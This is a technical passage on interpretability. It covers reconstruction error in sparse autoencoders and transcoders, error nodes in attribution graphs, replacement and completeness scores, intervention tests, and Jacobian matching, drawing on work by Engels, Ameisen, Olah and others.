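Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.30, of which 0.15 is linear error and 0.15 is nonlinear. If a wider SAE with the same L0 lowers the FVU to 0.22 and the nonlinear error stays at 0.15, the linear error falls to 0.07, about a third of the total. Widening the SAE further can't bring the FVU below 0.15 if the nonlinear error stays constant. Using more active features per token would lower this floor, since the nonlinear error shrank at higher L0, but it would also make explanations longer.

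Engels and colleagues interpret the split with a simple model. An activation consists of n sparse features with directions y_i and strengths w_i, plus a dense component that no small set of features can describe. An SAE learns only the m most common features, and learns them imperfectly, so its error is

$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

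The introduced error comes from errors in how the SAE represents features it has learned. Under this model, the linear error consists mainly of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error consists mainly of introduced error.

They checked this interpretation on artificial data in which they controlled each component. They treated SAE reconstructions as the true activations, hid some features, and added noise either to the input or to the SAE's output. The estimated dense error correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method failed when they built activations from random vectors instead of SAE features. It seems to depend on how the features are arranged, which researchers don't know for a real network.

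The nonlinear part of the error should also contain some missing features, because when there are more features than dimensions, the missing directions must overlap with the learned ones, and a linear map cannot fully separate them. The nonlinear error is therefore only an upper limit on the SAE's own mistakes.

Further tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The differences are small, and the nonlinear error seems to contain some ordinary features, though fewer than the linear error.

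Another test uses the length of the error. Suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength s_i. Because w_i is then 0 or s_i,

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i = \left(\sum_i s_i y_i\right)\cdot x$$

so a linear function predicts the squared length exactly. For whole activations, the prediction was almost perfect. It was also good for the linear error but clearly worse for the nonlinear error, which again suggests that sparse features make up less of the nonlinear part.

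### Both parts harm the predictions

Engels and colleagues inserted SAE reconstructions into Gemma 2 9B and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger benefit from the linear part. This suggests that the nonlinear error is not noise, because correcting noise should not help the model.

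This weakens the idea that half of the error is irrelevant, and it makes every substitution experiment harder to interpret. If the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes introduced by the SAE, those mistakes do about as much damage as missing features of the same size. A large increase in loss shows that the reconstruction contains harmful errors, but not that it is missing a feature the network uses, because misjudging the strength of a known feature can be just as harmful.

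### Removing the errors from a working model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured what the errors contribute to one behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They kept each error as a separate term, so the features and errors together reproduced every activation exactly.

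The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The teachers". To find the features and error terms that mattered, Marks and colleagues set each one to its value on a matching prompt with a singular subject and estimated how much the preference for the plural verb changed. They kept only the most influential ones and set the rest to their average values. Fewer than 100 features and error terms reproduced most of the model's performance.

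Removing all residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any selection of features could perform. Removing the errors of MLP and attention outputs did less damage, as expected, since this leaves the rest of the stream intact. The residual stream errors were removed at many layers together, so the disruption doesn't show that any single error contained much information.

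The model could not do the task with the errors alone, since removing a few important features eliminated its performance even when all the errors remained. The features therefore captured something essential about the mechanism. The errors contained something else the model needed, or at least kept the reconstructions from disrupting later layers.

Exchanging errors between prompts helps to show whether an error contains information about its prompt or only keeps activations realistic. If it only kept activations realistic, an error from a similar prompt should work nearly as well as the original. When Marks and colleagues exchanged errors, some had large estimated effects on the choice of verb, so those errors contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

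The features may still represent that information. Suppose a plural feature has a true strength of 5 and the SAE reconstructs it at 4. The error then contains 1 unit of that feature, and swapping this error with the error from a singular prompt would change the prediction. We would need to compare the error's direction with the directions of the known features to tell whether the SAE has no feature for the concept or only underestimates its strength. Marks and colleagues noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, which is compatible with either explanation.

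### Small errors can contain important information

The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that isolated the part of a concept's activation vector to which the model's output was especially sensitive. This part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it between two concepts in a task that asked for members of a category, the second concept appeared among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector.

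A transcoder with an FVU of 0.2 leaves enough variance unexplained that it could miss a component of this size. The experiment used proprietary models and didn't test whether SAEs or transcoders actually miss the component.

A large component can also be unimportant. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Braun and colleagues (2024) that the direction with the most variance had no functional effect after the first token of a text. An SAE trained on squared error used 593 features for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two. Omitting most of the detail in this direction would raise the FVU but hardly affect the model.

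*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for combinations of features. It compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three language tasks, and scores how badly the effects of features predict behaviour when several features act together. These scores had rank correlations with FVU between −0.11 and 0.03, so prompts and SAEs with larger reconstruction error were no more likely to have misleading feature effects.

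### Four explanations and a growing dictionary

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the error, which differ in what should happen when we add features to the dictionary and keep L0 fixed:

| Main content of the error | Effect of a larger dictionary | What else should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Error falls as the dictionary includes them | Training on a narrower subject |
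| Curved or multidimensional structure | Error falls, but slowly if there are many dimensions | More active features |
| Noise from superposition | Error reaches a floor | Nothing, but removing the noise does no harm |
| Training artefacts | Error may stay the same | Better training or a better encoder |

The shrinking linear error fits the rare-feature explanation. Gurnee's experiment found no link with token frequency, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a common word can appear in a rare context. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the probes of Engels and colleagues to SAEs trained on a single domain. Its hypothesis is that much of the error consists of unlearned linear features. If so, these SAEs should have a smaller linear error because they can devote all their features to one subject.

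Curved structure could explain why some of the error persists. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, and an SAE approximates the circle with evenly spaced directions, one active at a time. Averaged over the whole circle, 8 directions leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained and 16 leave about 1.3%, so doubling the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter. But on a curved surface with k dimensions, the squared error falls only in proportion to N^(−2/k) for N features. With ten dimensions, doubling the dictionary removes just 13% of the error, and such a slow decline could easily be mistaken for a lower limit.

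Using several features at once would help much more. In Gurnee's example, GPT-2 small's position information occupies about 20 dimensions, so describing it accurately takes about 20 active features. Nonlinear error falls at higher L0, which fits this explanation but could have other causes.

Noise from superposition would also produce a floor, but it does not seem to be the whole cause. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling law for SAEs fitted best with a constant error that no increase in width removes, and they suggested that dense structure such as Gaussian noise causes it. If the floor were only noise, restoring the nonlinear error in Gemma 2 9B should have barely reduced the loss, but it reduced the loss in proportion to the error's size.

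*ScopeSAE* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence that some of an activation is dispensable. With this SAE design, the error was perpendicular to the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the prediction loss most, so the error had no effect on the loss to first order. Removing it even lowered the model's loss below the original. The other SAEs in the comparison did not improve the loss, so the result may depend on the design. As with CLIP's improved accuracy, a lower loss is also a sign that the predictions have changed.

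Training artefacts exist, but the obvious ones seem too small to explain the whole error. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's feature directions and replaced its encoder with an algorithm that searches for better feature activations on each input, using the same number of active features. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. The feature directions could still be wrong, since the algorithm didn't adjust them.

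The explanations can also overlap. An SAE with no features for a circle leaves an error that is linear in the activation. Once it approximates the circle with eight directions, the remaining error is smaller but no longer linear. Adding features could therefore replace linear error from missing features with nonlinear approximation error, which might help keep the nonlinear error constant as the dictionary grows.

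### What carries over to transcoders

Transcoders can make all of these errors. They can also predict the wrong activation for a feature whose direction is correct, because they receive a layer's input rather than its output.

A study that splits up a transcoder's error should predict it linearly from the layer's input and, separately, from the layer's original output, because the two predictions measure different things. Suppose a layer computes |x| for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and its transcoder always returns 0, so the error is |x|. A linear function of the original output predicts this error perfectly, which correctly indicates a missing output feature, but a linear function of the input can't predict any of its variation because the positive and negative halves cancel.

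The skip connection of a skip transcoder can provide exactly the part of the error that is linear in the input. Adding this connection lowered the FVU in McDougall and colleagues' experiments, so the errors of plain transcoders probably contain a substantial linear part. This part could be a response spread over many dimensions, which sparse features describe inefficiently, rather than a set of rare features.

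The milder effects of errors in attention and MLP outputs are encouraging for transcoders, which also approximate the output of a single layer. However, those experiments kept each layer's original computation and changed only its output.

Few studies have yet tested transcoder errors directly. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a small test using the transcoders that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers looked for groups of features that represent French, German or Spanish in a translation task. When they removed the features for one language and strengthened those for another, the model switched to the intended answer in only 27% of cases. For some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active features did not change the output. The researchers attribute the poor result at least partly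 to relevant information in the error term.

The error could plausibly have supplied the language information, because removing a transcoder's features while keeping its error leaves any missed computation in place. But the information could also have come from less active features, or through attention and the rest of the residual stream. A better test would be to exchange only the error terms between a French and a German prompt. If the output language changed, that would show that the errors contain language information. Comparing them with the known feature directions would then show whether the transcoder had missed a feature or misjudged its strength.

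## Error nodes in explanations of single prompts

To explain a single prediction, researchers can measure a transcoder's errors on that prompt and add them back, as Ameisen and colleagues do. The resulting model always makes the same prediction as the original, but each error stays in the explanation as an error node, a contribution that nobody can interpret.

### Building the local replacement model

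Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoders, as in the experiments that replace every layer at once.

Next, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. An attention pattern is a set of weights that determines how much each token position takes from each earlier one. The attention layer uses these weights to move linearly transformed vectors between positions, so with the weights frozen, its remaining computation is linear. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number, and freezing that number turns normalisation into multiplication by a constant.

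Finally, they add the errors back. For each MLP layer ℓ and token position, the error is the constant vector

$$r_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - T_\ell(x_\ell)$$

where x_ℓ is the layer's original input on this prompt. The result is the local replacement model. It is local because these constants are correct for one prompt only.

The features' activation functions are now the only nonlinear steps left. Before its activation function, the input to a feature t is therefore a plain sum over tokens, earlier features and errors:

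$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of source s (1 for tokens and errors), and w_{s→t} is the sum over all linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers. In an attribution graph, each term of this sum is an edge, and the nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens.

### Why the match is always exact

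The first MLP layer in the local replacement model receives its original input x₁. Its transcoder output and error add up to T₁(x₁) + (MLP₁(x₁) − T₁(x₁)), which equals MLP₁(x₁). The next layer therefore also receives its original input, and the same cancellation happens at every layer up to the prediction.

This argument does not require a good transcoder. If a transcoder always returned zero, its error would equal the layer's whole output, and the match would still be exact.

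The earlier two-layer example, with original layers 2x and x², shows what the match conceals. The table compares three pairs of replacements, each with the errors measured at a starting value of 1. It then keeps these errors fixed and raises the starting value to 1.1:

| Replacements | Errors added back | Final value from 1 | Final value from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layers | – | 12 | 14.19 |
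| 2x + 0.1 and x² + 0.1 | −0.1 and −0.1 | 12 | 14.19 |
| 2x and 3x | 0 and 0 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 and 9 | 12 | 12.1 |

All three pairs match the original at 1. The pair that always overshoots by 0.1 responds correctly to the change, because its error really is constant. The pair that returns zero hardly responds at all. The most misleading pair is 2x and 3x. It has no error at 1 but responds too weakly, because 3x equals x² at 3 but has a smaller slope there.

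Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

### What an error node hides

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph treats the error at layer 10 as a constant, although in the real network it depends on the layer's input, and therefore on the tokens and features before it.

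Suppose a model reads a question about Dallas, and an MLP layer uses the city's name to add information about Texas that the transcoder misses. A later feature for Texas then gets much of its input from an error node. The graph shows that the feature was active and influenced the answer, but it doesn't connect the feature to the word "Dallas". A reader of the graph might conclude that the city mattered less than it did.

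If a signal passes through a chain of similar features in successive layers and the transcoder at one layer lacks the relevant feature, the signal cannot be traced back past that layer. Ameisen and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can skip such chains.

In another of their examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malicious code that searches for passwords, and disguises the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refuses. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace what activated the refusal features. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the text is very unlike ordinary prompts and the CLT probably predicts the model's activations badly. Unfortunately, unusual prompts like this one are often the ones safety researchers most want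 to explain.

The local replacement model also keeps error nodes fixed when a researcher intervenes on the graph. If an intervention slightly changes a layer's input, the true error changes too, unless the transcoder's Jacobian matches the original layer's. Leaving out this change may matter because errors are not necessarily noise unrelated to the input. Experiments that swapped SAE errors between prompts have shown that these errors can carry information about the prompt.

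Some gaps in an explanation don't produce an error node. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step was in the attention patterns.

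The graph also omits inactive features by default, even when an explanation depends on them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, one has to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give exact formulas for both. Let A_{v,u} be the direct effect of node u on node v. The formulas ignore signs and rescale the incoming edges of each node so that they add up to 1:

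$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

Multiplying these shares along a path gives the strength of the path. The total influence of one node on another is the sum over paths of every length:

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

Every path that leads to the predicted token t starts at either a token of the prompt or an error node, so the influences of all these starting points on t add up to 1. The replacement score is the part that starts at the set E of prompt tokens:

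$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \in E} B_{t,u}$$

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that starts at a token cannot pass through one. The replacement score is therefore the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the prediction.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node v with inputs, let f_v be the share of its direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the prediction:

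$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The predicted token itself counts with a weight of 1.

Consider a graph in which the prediction draws 0.7 of its influence from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature draws 0.6 of its own input from a token and 0.4 from another error node. Only one path runs from the token to the prediction, so the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For completeness, the prediction has a weight of 1 and an error-free share of 0.7, while the feature has a weight of 0.7 and an error-free share of 0.6:

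$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.12}{1.7} \approx 0.66$$

The same graph therefore has a completeness score of 66% but a replacement score of 42%. The gap widens with the length of the path. If 80% of the influence is free of error at each step of a chain, completeness is 80% however long the chain is, but only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the influence remains after five steps. The replacement score is therefore more useful for understanding how the prompt led to the answer, since completeness can be high even when most of the influence can't be traced back to the prompt.

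### Scores on real models

Three groups have published scores for their transcoders:

| Source | Model | Replacement layers | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | 0.902 | 0.617 |
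| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, JumpReLU | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Per-Layer TopK | 0.894 | 0.577 |

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for training CLTs, reports higher scores for the small models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, at about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. These figures come from different models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

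The figures for the 18-layer model come from a single prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, although Shi and colleagues cite them as general results. In that example, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter paths are less likely to pass through an error node.

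A rough calculation supports them. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the prediction had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. If each step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLTs, close to the actual 0.61 and 0.37. Nearly all of the CLT's advantage in this example would then come from its shorter paths rather than from smaller errors at each step.

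This makes the higher score ambiguous. A CLT that skips stages of the original computation, as it may have done in the Copenhagen example, gets a better replacement score even though its account is less faithful.

Zhuo and colleagues compare four CLTs more systematically, using the same 100 prompts for each. In their 36-layer model, Per-Layer TopK keeps 10 features active in each layer, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features across all layers, so it can use more of them in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. Cross-Layer TopK had a lower FVU than Per-Layer TopK (27.1% versus 27.6%) and a higher replacement score (0.617 versus 0.577).

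The JumpReLU transcoder doesn't fit this pattern. It had the highest FVU of the four, at 32.2%, but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which provide more paths for influence to bypass the error nodes.

The way the scores treat signs may also contribute. Suppose two features contribute +3 and −2 to a target, and an error node contributes +1. The features and the error each supply half of the net input of 2, but the formula uses absolute values, so it assigns five sixths of the influence to the features. Because an error node is a single vector, opposing contributions within it cancel before the formula takes the absolute value, while those from separate features do not. Splitting a layer's output into more features can therefore raise the score even if the error is just as large.

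### When a better replacement gets a worse score

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, compares the replacement score with other measures of quality. For transcoders of the same design, a lower reconstruction error usually went with a higher replacement score, but two experiments were exceptions.

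On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction errors than plain PLTs but no better replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues think that the transcoders' linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers and amplifies their effect. Anything the linear path gets right lowers the reconstruction error, but the replacement score counts only what the path carries from earlier features. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, skip transcoders kept some advantage.

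In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, meaning the altered model behaved more like the original, and the FVU hardly changed. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning a slightly larger share of the influence in the model's graphs came from errors. Behavioural fidelity and the replacement score therefore measure different things, and improving one can make the other worse.

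Draye and colleagues tried training transcoders on the replacement score itself and found the results unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error remains the usual training target. Even if training on the score worked, it could reward unfaithful replacements. In the two-layer example, the replacements 2x and 3x have no error nodes at 1 and would get a perfect replacement score, even though they respond wrongly to a change.

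A more basic gap, according to Shi and colleagues, is that nobody uses a bound on the transcoder's error to bound the error in the graph's edges. If an edge has a weight of 0.3, a reader can't tell from the graph whether the corresponding influence in the original model is between 0.2 and 0.4 or could be zero. Reconstruction error can't provide this range because it measures error in the layer's outputs on the data, while the edges depend on how those outputs change with the layer's inputs.

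### Pruning makes the graph less complete

The scores above usually describe graphs too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the prediction, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. When they recompute the scores, they count the removed nodes as errors.

For a prompt that asks for an acronym, they show the cost at four levels of pruning:

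| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the part they consider most interesting. They choose not to score these diagrams, because a diagram can leave out necessary but dull features, such as those that recognise a mathematics problem. This is reasonable, but it means the explanation people read has no completeness score of its own.

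### Testing the graph on the original model

Researchers can test a graph's predictions. If the graph shows that feature A activates feature B, which activates feature C, then suppressing A in the original model should weaken C.

Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation and compute what the feature would then write to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They hold those outputs fixed and let the original model compute the later layers, with attention patterns still frozen.

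In such a test, B responds as expected almost automatically, or "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The edge from A to B is the linear effect of A's decoder vectors on B's encoder vector, and the intervention applies nearly the same calculation. The effects on C and on the prediction are informative because they have to pass through original MLP layers.

One of their tests concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway weakened and the size pathways stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiment is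 better evidence that the last digit and the size have separate pathways than it is for any detailed account of the digits.

These case studies are also lenient tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and often chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often did not change the prediction, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. One possible reason is that the errors, which the intervention leaves in place, contain some of the same information.

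Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on the graphs of 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The graphs' influence values and the measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This coefficient compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, so the graphs were fairly good at identifying which features would affect which others. But the comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graphs correctly predicted the direction of each change.

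### Testing the local replacement model as a whole

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature at one token position in both the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

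If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling cannot bring the normalised squared error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. An error of 0.4 is close to this limit, so at this point the local replacement model's response is about the right size, and most of the discrepancy comes from the response's direction. With the usual normalisation, the discrepancy is still about 63% as long as the true response.

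The agreement then worsened from layer to layer. The direction drifted gradually, while the size of the response could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. In the original model, a large change lengthens the residual stream, and dividing by the new length then limits the effect on later layers. Freezing the divisor removes this limit. The transcoders may also fail to reproduce how the original layers correct deviations.

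Larger CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones on direction, and their errors in size grew more. This is troubling because larger CLTs had lower reconstruction errors and higher replacement and completeness scores. More features evidently helped the CLT describe the activations on a prompt without helping it respond to changes as the original model does.

The PLTs' responses pointed in the right direction about as often as the CLT's. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLTs it then grew somewhat faster. These tests showed no gap between the two designs comparable to the one in their replacement scores, which was 0.61 against 0.37 in the example.

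Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their explanations may be accurate "at a very coarse level" but have much room to improve. That seems right, because the interventions support claims such as "this group of features contributes to the answer", but claims about the strength of an edge or a chain through many layers need separate tests.

### How often the graphs explain anything

Published case studies are a selection of the successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, applies the method to ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Shi and colleagues, its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. This figure is rough, because the researchers made the judgement themselves and called it hard to quantify. It also measures how often the graphs were informative, which may differ from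 how often they were correct.

Lindsey and colleagues report that other groups' replications of the method reproduced many of the original findings and generally produced sensible graphs, though some parts were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. For example, the graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" contained features for Texas, followed by features for saying "Austin", as well as direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

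The review also reports that in many cases, error nodes were "simply too prevalent" for the researchers to trace the important parts of the computation.

Goodfire's replication studied year completion, a task on which Dunefsky and colleagues had tested a transcoder and which other researchers had already explained in another way. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to Lindsey and colleagues, the replication's CLTs readily produced interpretable features that helped with the task. One was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

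This account differs from the earlier one, mainly because some features respond to only a narrow range of years. According to the review, this is probably a consequence of training for sparsity. If so, the original model might compare the two years by a more general rule, which the CLT breaks up into many special cases. A graph for one prompt can't settle this, since it shows only the cases that apply to that prompt. The Goodfire researchers suggest studying graphs for many different years together.

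Addition raises the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. But attribution graphs for addition show features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

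The lookup table could match the model's answer on each prompt with few error nodes and still miss the rule that connects its entries. Agreement between replications does little to rule this out, because transcoders trained for sparsity in different laboratories may split the same rule in the same way.

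## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

It is much easier to tell whether a transcoder has replaced a rule with a lookup table when the rule is already known. Some researchers have therefore tested replacements on networks they built by hand or trained so that the true computation is easy to read. They can then compare the steps of the computation as well as its outputs.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

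Olah's toy model, from August 2025, is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough for this:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron returns 0 and the second returns 0.4. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learned almost exactly these neurons.

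Olah then chose one special input p, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, and repeated it throughout the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new kind of feature, which adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(c\,p\cdot x - b)$$

This feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, activates on p and writes p. The original layer has no such feature because it treats p like any other input.

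Datapoint features of this kind form only if the data repeats an input and training rewards sparsity. The general solution needs three active features to handle p, one for each nonzero number, while memorising p needs only one datapoint feature. If the sparsity penalty is λ per active feature and p makes up a share r of the data, memorising p lowers the average penalty by 2λr, which is negligible if either λ or r is close to zero. Olah varied λ and r and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

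A transcoder built by hand shows how this changes the computation. Consider only inputs without negative numbers, and let c = 1 and b = 2. In Olah's experiment, the ordinary features for the first three numbers had rotated so that they no longer activated on p. The feature ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and its two counterparts for x₂ and x₃ have this property. The results for the first three numbers are:

| Input | Original output | Transcoder output |
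|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder is exact on p and whenever at most one of the three numbers is nonzero. If each number is nonzero 5% of the time, it makes a mistake on about 0.7% of the ordinary inputs, so its average error is small. But it computes the output for p by the wrong mechanism. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 also lowers the transcoder's second and third outputs, so someone studying it would wrongly conclude that these outputs depend on the first input in the original layer.

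This example shows that training replacements layer by layer gives only limited assurance that they are faithful. The transcoder had just one nonlinear step of its own, yet it still used a different mechanism from the original model's.

However, a datapoint feature in a real transcoder may be correct. Olah thinks language models very probably memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder would then need features for that data. To tell whether the original memorised a datapoint too, or only the transcoder did, researchers have to compare the two on inputs close to that datapoint.

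### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian makes this comparison for very small changes. For the first three numbers, the Jacobians of the original layer and the hand-built transcoder at p are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_T = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs at p are identical, but six of the nine derivatives differ. Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the training loss for the squared differences between all the entries:

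$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_T \rVert_F^2$$

Computing this directly would be very expensive. For a layer with 768 dimensions, each Jacobian has about 590,000 entries, and it changes from one token position to the next. Fortunately, a random vector v gives an estimate that is correct on average:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_T \rVert_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_T\,v \rVert_2^2$$

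The constant K depends on the distribution of v, and is 1 if each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the example, the squared length on the right is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the number of derivatives that differ. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, can calculate the product of a Jacobian and a vector with little compute, without constructing the whole matrix.

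With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared. The match still wasn't perfect, because the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could also satisfy the Jacobian penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, at x = 1, a feature ReLU(100x − 99.99) with an output weight of 0.01 has an activation of 0.01 and adds only 0.0001 to the output, but it adds 1 to the slope. A sparsity penalty on the sum of activations hardly discourages such features, so training could use them to correct the Jacobian while leaving the datapoint feature in place. Olah reduced this risk with a penalty based on tanh, which levels off for large activations and so comes closer to counting the active features. He also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

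The original Jacobian may also not be quite the right target. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. When the feature is active, all ten neurons are on, so the layer also responds weakly to changes in those other features. Each singular value of the Jacobian measures how strongly the layer responds in one direction. Olah expects one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that matched all ten would copy side effects of superposition. Some mismatch is therefore desirable, but there is no established way to decide how much.

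Olah calls the note "very preliminary", and its experiment shows only that the penalty can remove one planted feature from a tiny layer. Real transcoders have room to improve at matching Jacobians. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders for Gemma 3 matched the original Jacobians less closely than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons did.

### Two steps that become one

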